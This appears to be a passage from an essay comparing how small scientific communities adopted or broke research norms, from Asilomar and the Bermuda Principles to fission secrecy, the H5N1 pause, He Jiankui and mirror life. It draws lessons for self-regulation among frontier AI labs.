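Frontier researchers may fit this description better than their employers, because each company hides its plans from the others. Power is also uneven, since an engineer can gossip about an executive but can do little else to him.

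A more serious problem is that Ellickson's theory concerns the welfare of the group's own members. He also studied whalers, whose customs settled who owned a harpooned whale but did nothing to prevent overhunting. Most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm don't work at a frontier lab. If the theory is right, close-knit labs would probably develop norms against practices that embarrass the whole industry sooner than norms against risks that fall mainly on the public.

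In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave a different reason to expect more from small groups. Each member of a small group gets a larger share of any common benefit, so one member may find it worthwhile to pay the whole cost. Suppose a safety programme costs 10 and brings the industry public trust worth 40. A lab that receives half of the benefit gains 20 and would pay for the programme alone, while a lab that receives a tenth gains only 4 and would wait for someone else to pay.

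If the programme delays a launch and the large lab loses another 15 in sales, mostly to competitors, the lab's total cost rises to 25 and it no longer gains by acting alone. The industry as a whole might still gain, since most of those sales stay within it. Concentration gives the large lab more reason to care about the common benefit, but it can also mean that a single rival picks up all the customers the lab loses.

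Competition weakens norms among individual scientists too. In a survey at 50 American universities, a quarter of doctoral and postdoctoral trainees said that someone had refused them data, materials or code, according to ScienceBlog's *Studies examine withholding of scientific data among researchers, trainees*. Refusals were more common in highly competitive groups. Only 8% admitted to refusing a request themselves, and life scientists were less likely to do so than trainees in engineering or computer science. Refusals by senior scientists may explain part of the gap, but trainees may also be reluctant to admit breaking a norm of sharing.

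### When should concentration help?

The models and experiments predict that concentration will speed up the spread of a norm when researchers can see whether other labs follow it, when each of them knows several people who do, and when following it has few disadvantages compared with ignoring it. It also helps if the practice isn't associated with one faction. The practice of publishing safety frameworks should therefore spread quickly among a few labs. A framework is public and stays visible for years, and a lab can write one without delaying a product.

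Concentration should slow the spread of a new norm if the community already follows a different one and penalises people who depart from it. A small field can then be harder to change than a large one, because a dissenter has fewer other places to work and fewer strangers to win over. If the few labs are also fierce rivals, researchers may wait for someone at another company to move first, even if they all want the change.

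A close-knit field could quickly adopt a better test for dangerous capabilities if its early results are good, or abandon it just as quickly if they are poor by chance. It would be safer if at least one capable group, perhaps an outside evaluator, kept trying the test after the others had given up.

The norm of holding back a finished model is the hardest to spread. Outsiders often can't see that a lab has done it, competitors can win customers during the delay, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the industry. Close ties between researchers could still help by showing them how many others support a delay, but the ties alone wouldn't make delaying less costly for their employers.

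## When have small groups of scientists made a research norm stick?

In 1974, molecular biologists paused some of the most promising experiments in their field for about seven months. Genome scientists agreed in 1996 to release DNA sequences daily, and in 2005 a group of medical editors began requiring researchers to register clinical trials before starting them. A small group wrote the rule each time, but how well others followed it depended largely on gatekeepers. These are journals, conferences, funders or regulators that can withhold something researchers need if they don't follow a rule.

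### Recombinant DNA: from a worry to a pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 can make human cells in a dish cancerous. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop. That summer Berg also discussed the hazards until midnight with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

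Berg at first saw no real danger but suspended the work that winter, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. By then he had heard from several worried colleagues, which fits complex contagion, though one case can't show that he needed to hear from more than one of them.

Caution put Berg's group at a disadvantage. By 1972 Mertz had built molecules that might have made her the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed them. The next year another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen to clone frog DNA in bacteria, an experiment that seemed much less likely to raise safety concerns. Berg learned of it only afterwards and was upset to have lost priority.

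The worry became a shared one in June 1973, at a small research meeting with 143 registered scientists. After Boyer described his methods, someone remarked, "Well, now we can put together any DNAs we want to." The chairs set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the risks. Attendees strongly supported sending a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to set up an expert panel, but only a slim majority wanted to publish it (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

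The academy turned to Berg, whose group of eight met for a day in April 1974. Some members felt a moratorium would infringe on scientists' right to design their own experiments, but in a letter published in *Science* on 26 July, the group called on colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy. The group also called for an international meeting and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

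The pause was voluntary in the United States, but it rested on more than peer pressure. Britain's Medical Research Council, a government funder, essentially banned the experiments. At least one company shipped the enzymes for cutting DNA with a notice forbidding buyers to use them for those experiments.

### The Asilomar meeting and the NIH guidelines

The international meeting took place at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975. Berg drew up a list of about 150 scientists from suggestions by his organising committee and the chairs of three working groups. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, puts attendance at 155: 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. Peterson counts 153, including four lawyers.

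The organisers invited one well-known critic, Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, a member of the radical group Science for the People. Beckwith couldn't come and suggested a postdoctoral researcher from the same group, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior people. They also considered Ethan Signer of MIT, who proposed to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but they did not invite him.

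At first, some participants were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous, in case the pause became a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed complacent. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, also suggested breeding bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. On the last day, the participants debated a draft section by section and voted by show of hands.

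The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats, careful handling and disinfection, and a ban on eating and smoking in the laboratory. The highest required air locks, showers on the way out and treatment of waste air. Most research could resume at one of these levels. The exceptions were experiments with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, with toxin genes, or with more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

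Within four years, the researchers in this network had noticed the danger, stopped the work and written rules, but they had not settled how to enforce them. The draft apparently included a section on monitoring compliance, which the participants never discussed. The organisers left it out of the final statement and asked individual scientists to use the proposals as a guide until national bodies had their own codes.

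In July 1976, the NIH published guidelines that broadly followed the experts' recommendations. Scientists with government funding now had to comply, but companies spending their own money did not. The guidelines were strict enough to change research plans. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required the most secure type of laboratory, so Boyer arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. The threat of losing a grant did not deter everyone, and a university laboratory in San Francisco broke the guidelines in 1977.

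### Did Asilomar ask too narrow a question?

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique. Critics have argued ever since that the participants discussed how to do the research safely but not whether to do it, and that people the technology might affect had no say. The organisers taped the sessions but promised to use the recordings only as an archive, and recommended that nobody copy or distribute them.

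Money was another neglected subject. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, both of whom had signed Berg's letter. Berg knew about the application, but most researchers in the field did not, and he worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions. At Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss the application when a coauthor asked about it. Stanford's lawyers said that neither inventor would profit personally from the patent, but Boyer cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976.

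The organisers defended the small meeting of experts by saying it allowed "the most frank and searching analysis" of the risks. Baltimore thought that questions of ethics and politics could obscure the technical ones. The meeting did include a session on law and ethics, and the journalists could tell the public what had happened. The participants struggled to agree on laboratory precautions in three and a half days, so it seems unlikely that they would have agreed on eugenics.

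This defends the meeting fairly well, but it is a weaker defence of how the NIH then wrote its guidelines. At a public hearing on the proposed guidelines, some speakers asked for more public representation. Roy Curtiss, a leading scientist in the field, warned that researchers might seem to have a vested interest in the rules they were helping to write. The NIH had time to consult more widely than the Asilomar organisers had, yet it largely kept the experts' approach.

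Asilomar is also an easier case for self-regulation than it may appear. Ellickson's theory predicts that close-knit groups will protect their own members better than they protect outsiders. Laboratory staff would have been the first people infected by a dangerous new microbe, so researchers had a selfish reason to be careful as well as a public-spirited one.

### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort, from 1990 to 2003, to read the complete DNA sequence of humans and several other species. Since 1992, American funders had required its laboratories to release data within six months. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the much stricter rule of daily release to the smaller community of biologists who studied a nematode worm. Two of them, John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States, had become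 leaders in human sequencing and brought the practice with them.

Sulston and Waterston proposed the norm to about 50 invited scientists and administrators at a hotel in Bermuda in February 1996. The meeting's main sponsor was the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded Sulston's work. Many participants worried about releasing errors, and one said that people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Another told Sulston and Waterston that they were powerful enough to have basically won him over, though he was still a little uncomfortable. Both the concentration of influence in two people and the small number of laboratories mattered here.

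By the end of the meeting, Sulston had written on a whiteboard that large centres should automatically release any stretch of human sequence longer than 1,000 DNA letters, preferably daily. Those present voted by show of hands. Official reports called the result unanimous, but Francis Collins, who directed the NIH's genome centre, wrote both "endorsed unanimously" and "I think we agreed" in his notes. Maynard Olson, a prominent geneticist who had boycotted the meeting, doubted that even a majority had agreed. Olson supported open data but thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check that its machines were working properly.

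The vote was not binding, and Collins later said that most people in the room had no authority to make the decision. The Wellcome Trust made the principles a condition of its human sequencing grants that year. In April the NIH's genome centre added a looser version to its grants, requiring release "as rapidly as possible". Together the NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, so a centre that disliked the rule had few other sources of funding.

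Centres that fell behind were also easy to spot, because the data were supposed to appear on public websites. From 1997, participants compared how much each centre had promised with how much it had delivered. A centre could reserve new stretches of the genome only up to about three times the amount it had released the year before, so a slow centre could reserve less. Elbert Branscomb, who led the US Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called the system "punishment by public humiliation". But outsiders could see only when a centre released a sequence, not when it had produced it, so a delay of a few days would have been harder to detect than one of several months.

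Releasing data early meant giving up a head start on analysing them, and sometimes a patent. But it also helped the centres check one another's work and avoid sequencing the same stretch of DNA twice.

### Exceptions and a rival

The same rule put patents at greater risk in some countries than in others. American inventors could still apply for a patent up to a year after making a discovery public, but many other countries had no such grace period. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* reports that some groups meeting in Bermuda feared their funders or governments would not accept the rule.

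Germany's policy conflicted with it most openly. Laboratories there could keep data confidential for up to six months, and a group of German companies then had three months of privileged access. In March 1997 Collins and a senior US energy official warned the German research ministry that, if this continued, its programme would not count as part of the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing effort, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted the sequencing laboratories, but other German genome researchers remained under the old policy until 2004.

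Japanese rules could delay the release of finished sequences by up to six months. After a warning letter in 1998, the new Japanese programme followed the Bermuda Principles under an unwritten agreement. France's national sequencing centre followed them for its own projects but could not promise to in collaborations with other laboratories. Even among centres with NIH grants, only a few managed to release data daily, and in 1997 some centres released it only once a quarter. So the norm that stuck was to release data quickly and before publication, rather than within 24 hours.

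The NIH also couldn't simply ban patents, because a US law, the Bayh-Dole Act, gave grant holders the right to seek them. Instead, the agency discouraged patents on raw sequences and said it would monitor applications. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that the centres seem to have avoided such patents, though they obtained many others on genetic material.

Competition seems to have strengthened the arrangement. In May 1998 Craig Venter, who had opposed daily release, announced a company, later called Celera, that would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. Celera planned to release data quarterly, sell access to its database and patent some genes. Members of Congress asked whether the public project was still necessary, and Collins used daily release to argue that it was. The public centres then had little to gain by copying Celera's secrecy, because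 their openness had become a reason to keep funding them. Waterston later doubted that the principles would have had the same impact without Celera.

The norm also seems to have been a good one. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams compared genes first sequenced under the Bermuda Principles with genes that Celera's restrictions had covered. The openly released genes had 20–30% more scientific citations and a similar advantage in the development of diagnostic tests.

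### Compulsory registration of clinical trials

Medical researchers can mislead doctors by publishing only the trials that went well, or by changing which result counts as the main one after seeing the data. Both are easier to detect if researchers describe each trial in a public register before it starts. Reformers had called for registration for decades. According to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008), drug companies and researchers resisted because they feared that registration would be burdensome and stifle competition.

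In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represented about a dozen journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. *The ICMJE and URM* explains that trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register before the first patient joined, while trials already under way had until September 2005. The committee later endorsed a list of 20 items that each registry entry should contain.

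Researchers responded quickly. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, grew 73% in under five months, from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, credits the editors' policy with a substantial increase. But many of the new entries must have been for trials already under way, which the editors had allowed to register late, so the growth does not show that researchers were registering in time.

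Later audits found much weaker compliance with the rule on timing. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the share of trials registered in advance rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. More recent studies found rates of 59% in rheumatology and 69% among Swiss trials. These figures cover different kinds of trials, so they can't measure the trend precisely, but even at the highest rate, almost a third of trials did not comply. *Shoulder Arthroplasty Trials Are Infrequently Registered*, a much smaller audit, found that only five of 37 trials published between 2005 and 2015 had been registered in advance, though some may have started before the rule applied.

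Blanco and colleagues also tracked 176 trials that researchers submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without having registered them properly in advance. Most were registered late, a median of 193 days after the first patient joined. Other journals eventually published 155 of them, and 96 of those appeared in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rules. Only about one in six of the published papers openly disclosed the problem.

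Some researchers may not have understood the rule. Of 72 researchers who had registered trials late and answered a question about registration when they submitted their papers, 60 wrongly said they had registered in advance. Others may have been dishonest, since earlier research found that authors sometimes change a trial's start date in the register to make a late registration look early. To catch this, an editor has to compare each trial's register entry with the paper.

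### What makes a gatekeeper effective?

The table compares the conditions for enforcement in the three cases, with separate rows for the voluntary pause and the NIH guidelines.

| Norm | Number of actors | How others could spot a breach | Main costs of complying | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Probably a few hundred researchers | Talks, papers and gossip | Months of delay and perhaps a lost discovery | Colleagues, and a public funder in Britain |
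| NIH guidelines, 1976 | All government-funded US laboratories doing such work | Mostly reports from people in or near the laboratory | Secure facilities, or a change of method | The NIH |
| Bermuda Principles, 1996 | A few dozen centres at most, with five leading from 1999 | Missing data on public websites | A head start, some patents and visible errors | Two main funders, and the other centres |
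| Trial registration, 2005 | Teams running tens of thousands of trials | A registration date later than the first enrolment | Some paperwork, and less freedom to change the reported outcome | Editors, by rejecting a paper |

Trial registration was not the most successful of these norms, even though filling in 20 items is trivial next to running a trial. This suggests that the effort of complying was not the main obstacle. A researcher whom one journal rejects can try hundreds of others, whereas a genome centre that lost its NIH or Wellcome money would have struggled to replace it, and a centre outside the project would have missed what was then the most prestigious work in the field.

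A genome centre that fell behind could release its data the next day and return to good standing, but an editor usually discovers a late trial registration after the trial is over, when nobody can correct it. Rejecting the paper may also keep useful medical evidence from doctors. Editors therefore have a defensible reason to be lenient, which makes their threat to reject papers less credible.

The Bermuda Principles were easier to agree on and monitor because there were few producers, but concentrated funding gave them much of their force. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no obvious equivalent of that funding. No two funders pay for nine-tenths of the research, and a lab does not need a journal's permission to release a model.

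## When have such norms stalled or been broken?

In the spring of 1939, a few physicists tried to get the world's nuclear laboratories to stop publishing on uranium fission. Most of the people they approached agreed, but a team in Paris refused, and the plan collapsed within weeks. In 2012, flu researchers kept to a pause but never agreed on what should follow it. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited children. Colleagues who had known of his plan were dismayed, but they had not told any authority about it.

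### The attempt to keep fission secret

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it, a process called fission. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which could power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, years before anyone discovered fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his idea for a chain reaction would not work and found secrecy alien to science.

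In January 1939, Szilard raised the subject with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He warned of bombs "in the hands of certain governments" but made no firm request, and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had given up. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

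The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi considered publishing basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

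On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a refugee from Austria, cabled Halban a full plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan and expected the main British journals to cooperate. A group in Washington promised to hold back future papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that secrecy would work.

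Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work was harmless, since it concerned neutrons that appear some seconds after fission. Joliot still chose to publish. Columbia released its papers, and on 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy.

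### Why one group could undo the plan

Joliot's group had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and the team feared that if rivals published first, it would struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of German and Soviet hands. A bomb seemed remote to them because they imagined one made from tons of natural uranium.

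It also mattered who proposed the plan, because a small field doesn't help a norm much if its most respected members won't argue for it. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. Weart suggests that the French might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. But the physicists most concerned about fission had little influence, and Fermi, who had a great deal, was sceptical.

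Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives a slightly different reason for Joliot's refusal: an American had sent a letter to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Smyth may well be referring to the same Washington work. Joliot told Szilard on 19 April that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

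That is a reasonable condition for a secret, because one laboratory that publishes it reveals it to everyone. A genome centre that ignored the Bermuda Principles, by contrast, withheld only its own data. Suppose each laboratory has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, whatever the others do. Three laboratories would then keep the secret 86% of the time, ten 60%, and twenty 36%. Concentration makes such a norm easier to keep, but any one laboratory can still break it.

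The French also thought scientists everywhere were looking for the neutrons, when only the group at Columbia was doing a similar experiment. An agreement between the two groups might have delayed the news for a while. But neither group could be sure it would, and the request for secrecy reached Paris after the first French paper had appeared.

### What changed in 1940

Before the war, the Paris and Columbia groups had practised "a kind of collaboration by publication", each using the other's results, Kowarski recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American journals kept printing fission research, since the United States was still neutral. A government committee on uranium let the physicists decide whether to publish.

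Szilard held back one of his own papers and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold his doctoral thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists who agreed not to publish, because they were giving up a chance to make their names. Anderson and Fermi then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but agreed after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him. German scientists later wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of.

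In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a paper describing a first step towards making plutonium, a bomb material, because they had not seen the work's connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a system to catch such papers. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, and he circulated them to a small committee and told the editors whether to print them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

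According to Weart, this arrangement stopped all sensitive American publication on fission within a few weeks. Smyth calls it "purely voluntary" and very successful. A physicist could refuse to take part, but would then have had trouble finding an American journal to print the paper. The arrangement also helped physicists who meant no harm, because they no longer had to judge for themselves whether a result was dangerous.

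The design of Breit's system doesn't fully explain its success, because the 1939 plan had also included journal editors and protected priority. The war had changed opinions. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier, but "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The war had also kept European rivals from publishing first. Secrecy kept useful results from Germany, but it also protected the American project to build an atomic bomb, so its success doesn't settle whether it made the world safer.

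### The pause on H5N1 flu research

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year, groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan reported mutated versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to remove details that could help someone misuse the work (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

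On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They also agreed not to experiment with the versions that already spread between ferrets. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that Fouchier acknowledged a fear of government intervention. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. The NIH, which had funded both studies, promised that it and other American agencies would observe the pause. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, welcomed the pause but thought 60 days was too short to agree on an international plan.

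The researchers extended the pause. In March the advisory board reversed its advice and supported full publication of revised versions of both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had done enough to let the work resume. In January 2013 the original signatories and one new signatory declared the pause over.

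The signatories seem to have kept their word, so in a narrow sense the norm held for a year. But wider agreement stalled on when such experiments were acceptable. Canada had decided that easily transmissible H5N1 needed the highest level of laboratory containment, while a Dutch government adviser accepted a lower level with extra precautions. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* noted that researchers in the Netherlands, Canada and China could resume work, but laboratories in the United States or with American funding still had to wait for a decision.

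The people who paused the experiments also decided when to resume them, and several of them wanted to do the work. They may have been right to resume. They argued that a transmissible virus might emerge in nature anyway and that it was better to understand it first. But a pause that its members can end by agreement mainly provides time, and someone else has to use that time to write rules.

### From a pause to a funding ban

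American officials issued their first rules a month after the pause ended. From February 2013, the US health department would fund certain H5N1 experiments only if they met seven conditions. Epstein thinks the most important condition was that the virus could have evolved naturally. Without it, scientists might build a virus that would never otherwise have existed, and research meant to prepare for an outbreak would be the only likely cause of one.

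In 2014, American government laboratories reported several safety lapses, including a shipment of live anthrax bacteria and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None involved engineered pandemic viruses, but the lapses revived the dispute. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks. Another group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. In October the government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The health department issued a replacement review system in December 2017.

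A broader policy, without the condition about natural evolution, followed in 2024. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced that policy with a ban on federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers experiments that could seriously harm society, for example by making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

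The new ban is a strong penalty, but scientists disagree about whether it targets the right experiments. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy might be both too loose and too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would hamper responses to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

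A gatekeeper can therefore enforce a rule that the field itself doesn't accept. Scientists may comply to keep their grants, but such a rule depends on the funder and can change with the government. All these policies also applied only to research with federal funding or at institutions that receive it. According to the 2026 policy, stopping privately funded work would require new legislation.

### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

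The gene-editing tool CRISPR lets scientists cut DNA at a chosen place. If they edit an embryo, the child can pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until safety questions were resolved and there was broad social agreement. David Baltimore, who chaired the summit, had also helped organise the 1975 Asilomar meeting.

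The statement named no one to judge whether the conditions had been met. In 2017 a report by the US National Academies added that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight. Most scientists read this as a distant possibility, but someone who wanted to go ahead could read it as encouragement.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, went ahead and in November 2018 announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells. Their father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had simpler ways to avoid infecting a child. A third edited child was born later.

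Several American scientists had known or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford, heard about the plan early in 2018 and told He Jiankui in person that it was reckless. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui's postdoctoral research at Stanford, urged him to get ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy by email that April. Mello objected and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies for months, as the Associated Press later reported.

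All of them seem to have endorsed the norm, and none took their concerns to an authority that could have intervened. They had heard about the work in confidence, and it wasn't obvious whom to tell, since no international body handled such reports and an American professor had no standing with a Chinese hospital. He Jiankui also claimed to have ethical approval, which Chinese investigators later found he had forged. Some of his confidants may have felt they had done their duty by sternly warning him in private, or hoped the warning had changed his mind. A scientist who knew that others had also objected might have been more willing to go public, but those objections were hard to discover because they were made in private.

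Close professional ties thus brought the warning signs to people who could recognise them, but not to anyone who could stop the experiment. In 2019 Stanford cleared its researchers of taking part and found that they had expressed serious concerns. That seems fair to the researchers, but it also shows how little the norm required of people who knew about a breach.

The penalties came afterwards. He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has specifically prohibited implanting edited embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. New regulations on clinical research with experimental biomedical techniques took effect in May 2026.

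In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a way for people to report suspected illegal or unethical gene editing, which could have helped He Jiankui's confidants. In May 2025, three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, but later that year an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million for research into whether it could be done safely. Public funders can't threaten to withdraw private investment, though US law has for years kept the drug regulator from considering clinical trials of edited embryos.

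### Mirror life: a norm still in the making

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses mostly one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism, such as a bacterium, built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Natural predators might also be unable to eat it, which could let it spread through people, animals and plants.

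In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes the long technical report behind the warning, which called for a moratorium. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. The warning had a credibility that Szilard's lacked, because some of the people making it were among those best placed to do the work.

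*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026. The title quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that "pretty much everyone agrees" with it. But agreeing that nobody should build a mirror organism doesn't settle which experiments leading towards one to restrict. Individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, and some of the tools for making them would also help make a mirror cell. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban and others would accept heavy restrictions.

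As of September 2026, no government had banned research on creating mirror organisms by law, and scientists disagreed about whether it was time to do so. The strongest measure so far is a footnote in the new American policy, which counts creating mirror organisms as a way of making a biological agent more harmful and so bars federal money for it. Institutions that take federal money must also report such work if someone else pays for it. The policy only strongly encourages private laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures, although ignoring this may affect their later applications. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

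The norm against making mirror cells has been easy to follow so far because nobody is close enough to success to lose much by stopping. It will be harder to follow if a laboratory is a year or two away from making one and expects a rival to get there first. As with fission in 1939, a single group could then defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with the more successful ones. The group sizes are rough, and "rivalry" means how much a group stood to lose if others ignored the norm.

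| Norm | Size of group | Rivalry | Could others see a breach? | Gatekeeper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA pause, 1974–75 | Probably hundreds of researchers | Considerable | Often, through talks and papers | A public funder in Britain | Held until the rules came |
| Bermuda Principles, 1996 | A few dozen centres at most | High | Yes, if data were months late | Two main funders | Mostly held |
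| Trial registration, 2005 | Teams running tens of thousands of trials | Mixed | Yes, if someone checked the dates | Journals, but with many alternatives | Partly held |
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | About ten groups or fewer | High | Yes, but too late | None that covered every country | Failed |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | American nuclear physicists | Lower, with Europe silent | Yes, before printing | American journals | Held |
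| H5N1 pause, 2012 | 39 signatories | Moderate | Probably, on publication | The main US funder | Held, then lapsed |
| No births from edited embryos, 2015 | Many capable laboratories | High for anyone wanting to be first | Only if someone talked | A hospital committee, bypassed by forgery | Broken |
| No mirror organisms, 2024 | A few laboratories so far | Low so far | Uncertain | US federal funders | Undecided |

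Having few participants did not guarantee success. The attempt to keep fission research secret failed in 1939, even though it involved fewer groups than the Bermuda Principles did. Detecting a breach in time to act mattered more than whether the breach was visible. Breit's committee read papers before they were published, and the genome funders could press a slow centre to catch up, but nobody could take back the French estimate or undo the edits to a child's DNA.

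Effective gatekeepers correlate most closely with success, but eight cases can't show that they caused it. The Wellcome Trust and the NIH enforced daily data release after leading scientists had already proposed it, so a gatekeeper may partly be a sign that a norm has influential supporters. The H5N1 researchers also had a powerful funder behind them, but the norm still lapsed outside that funder's reach.

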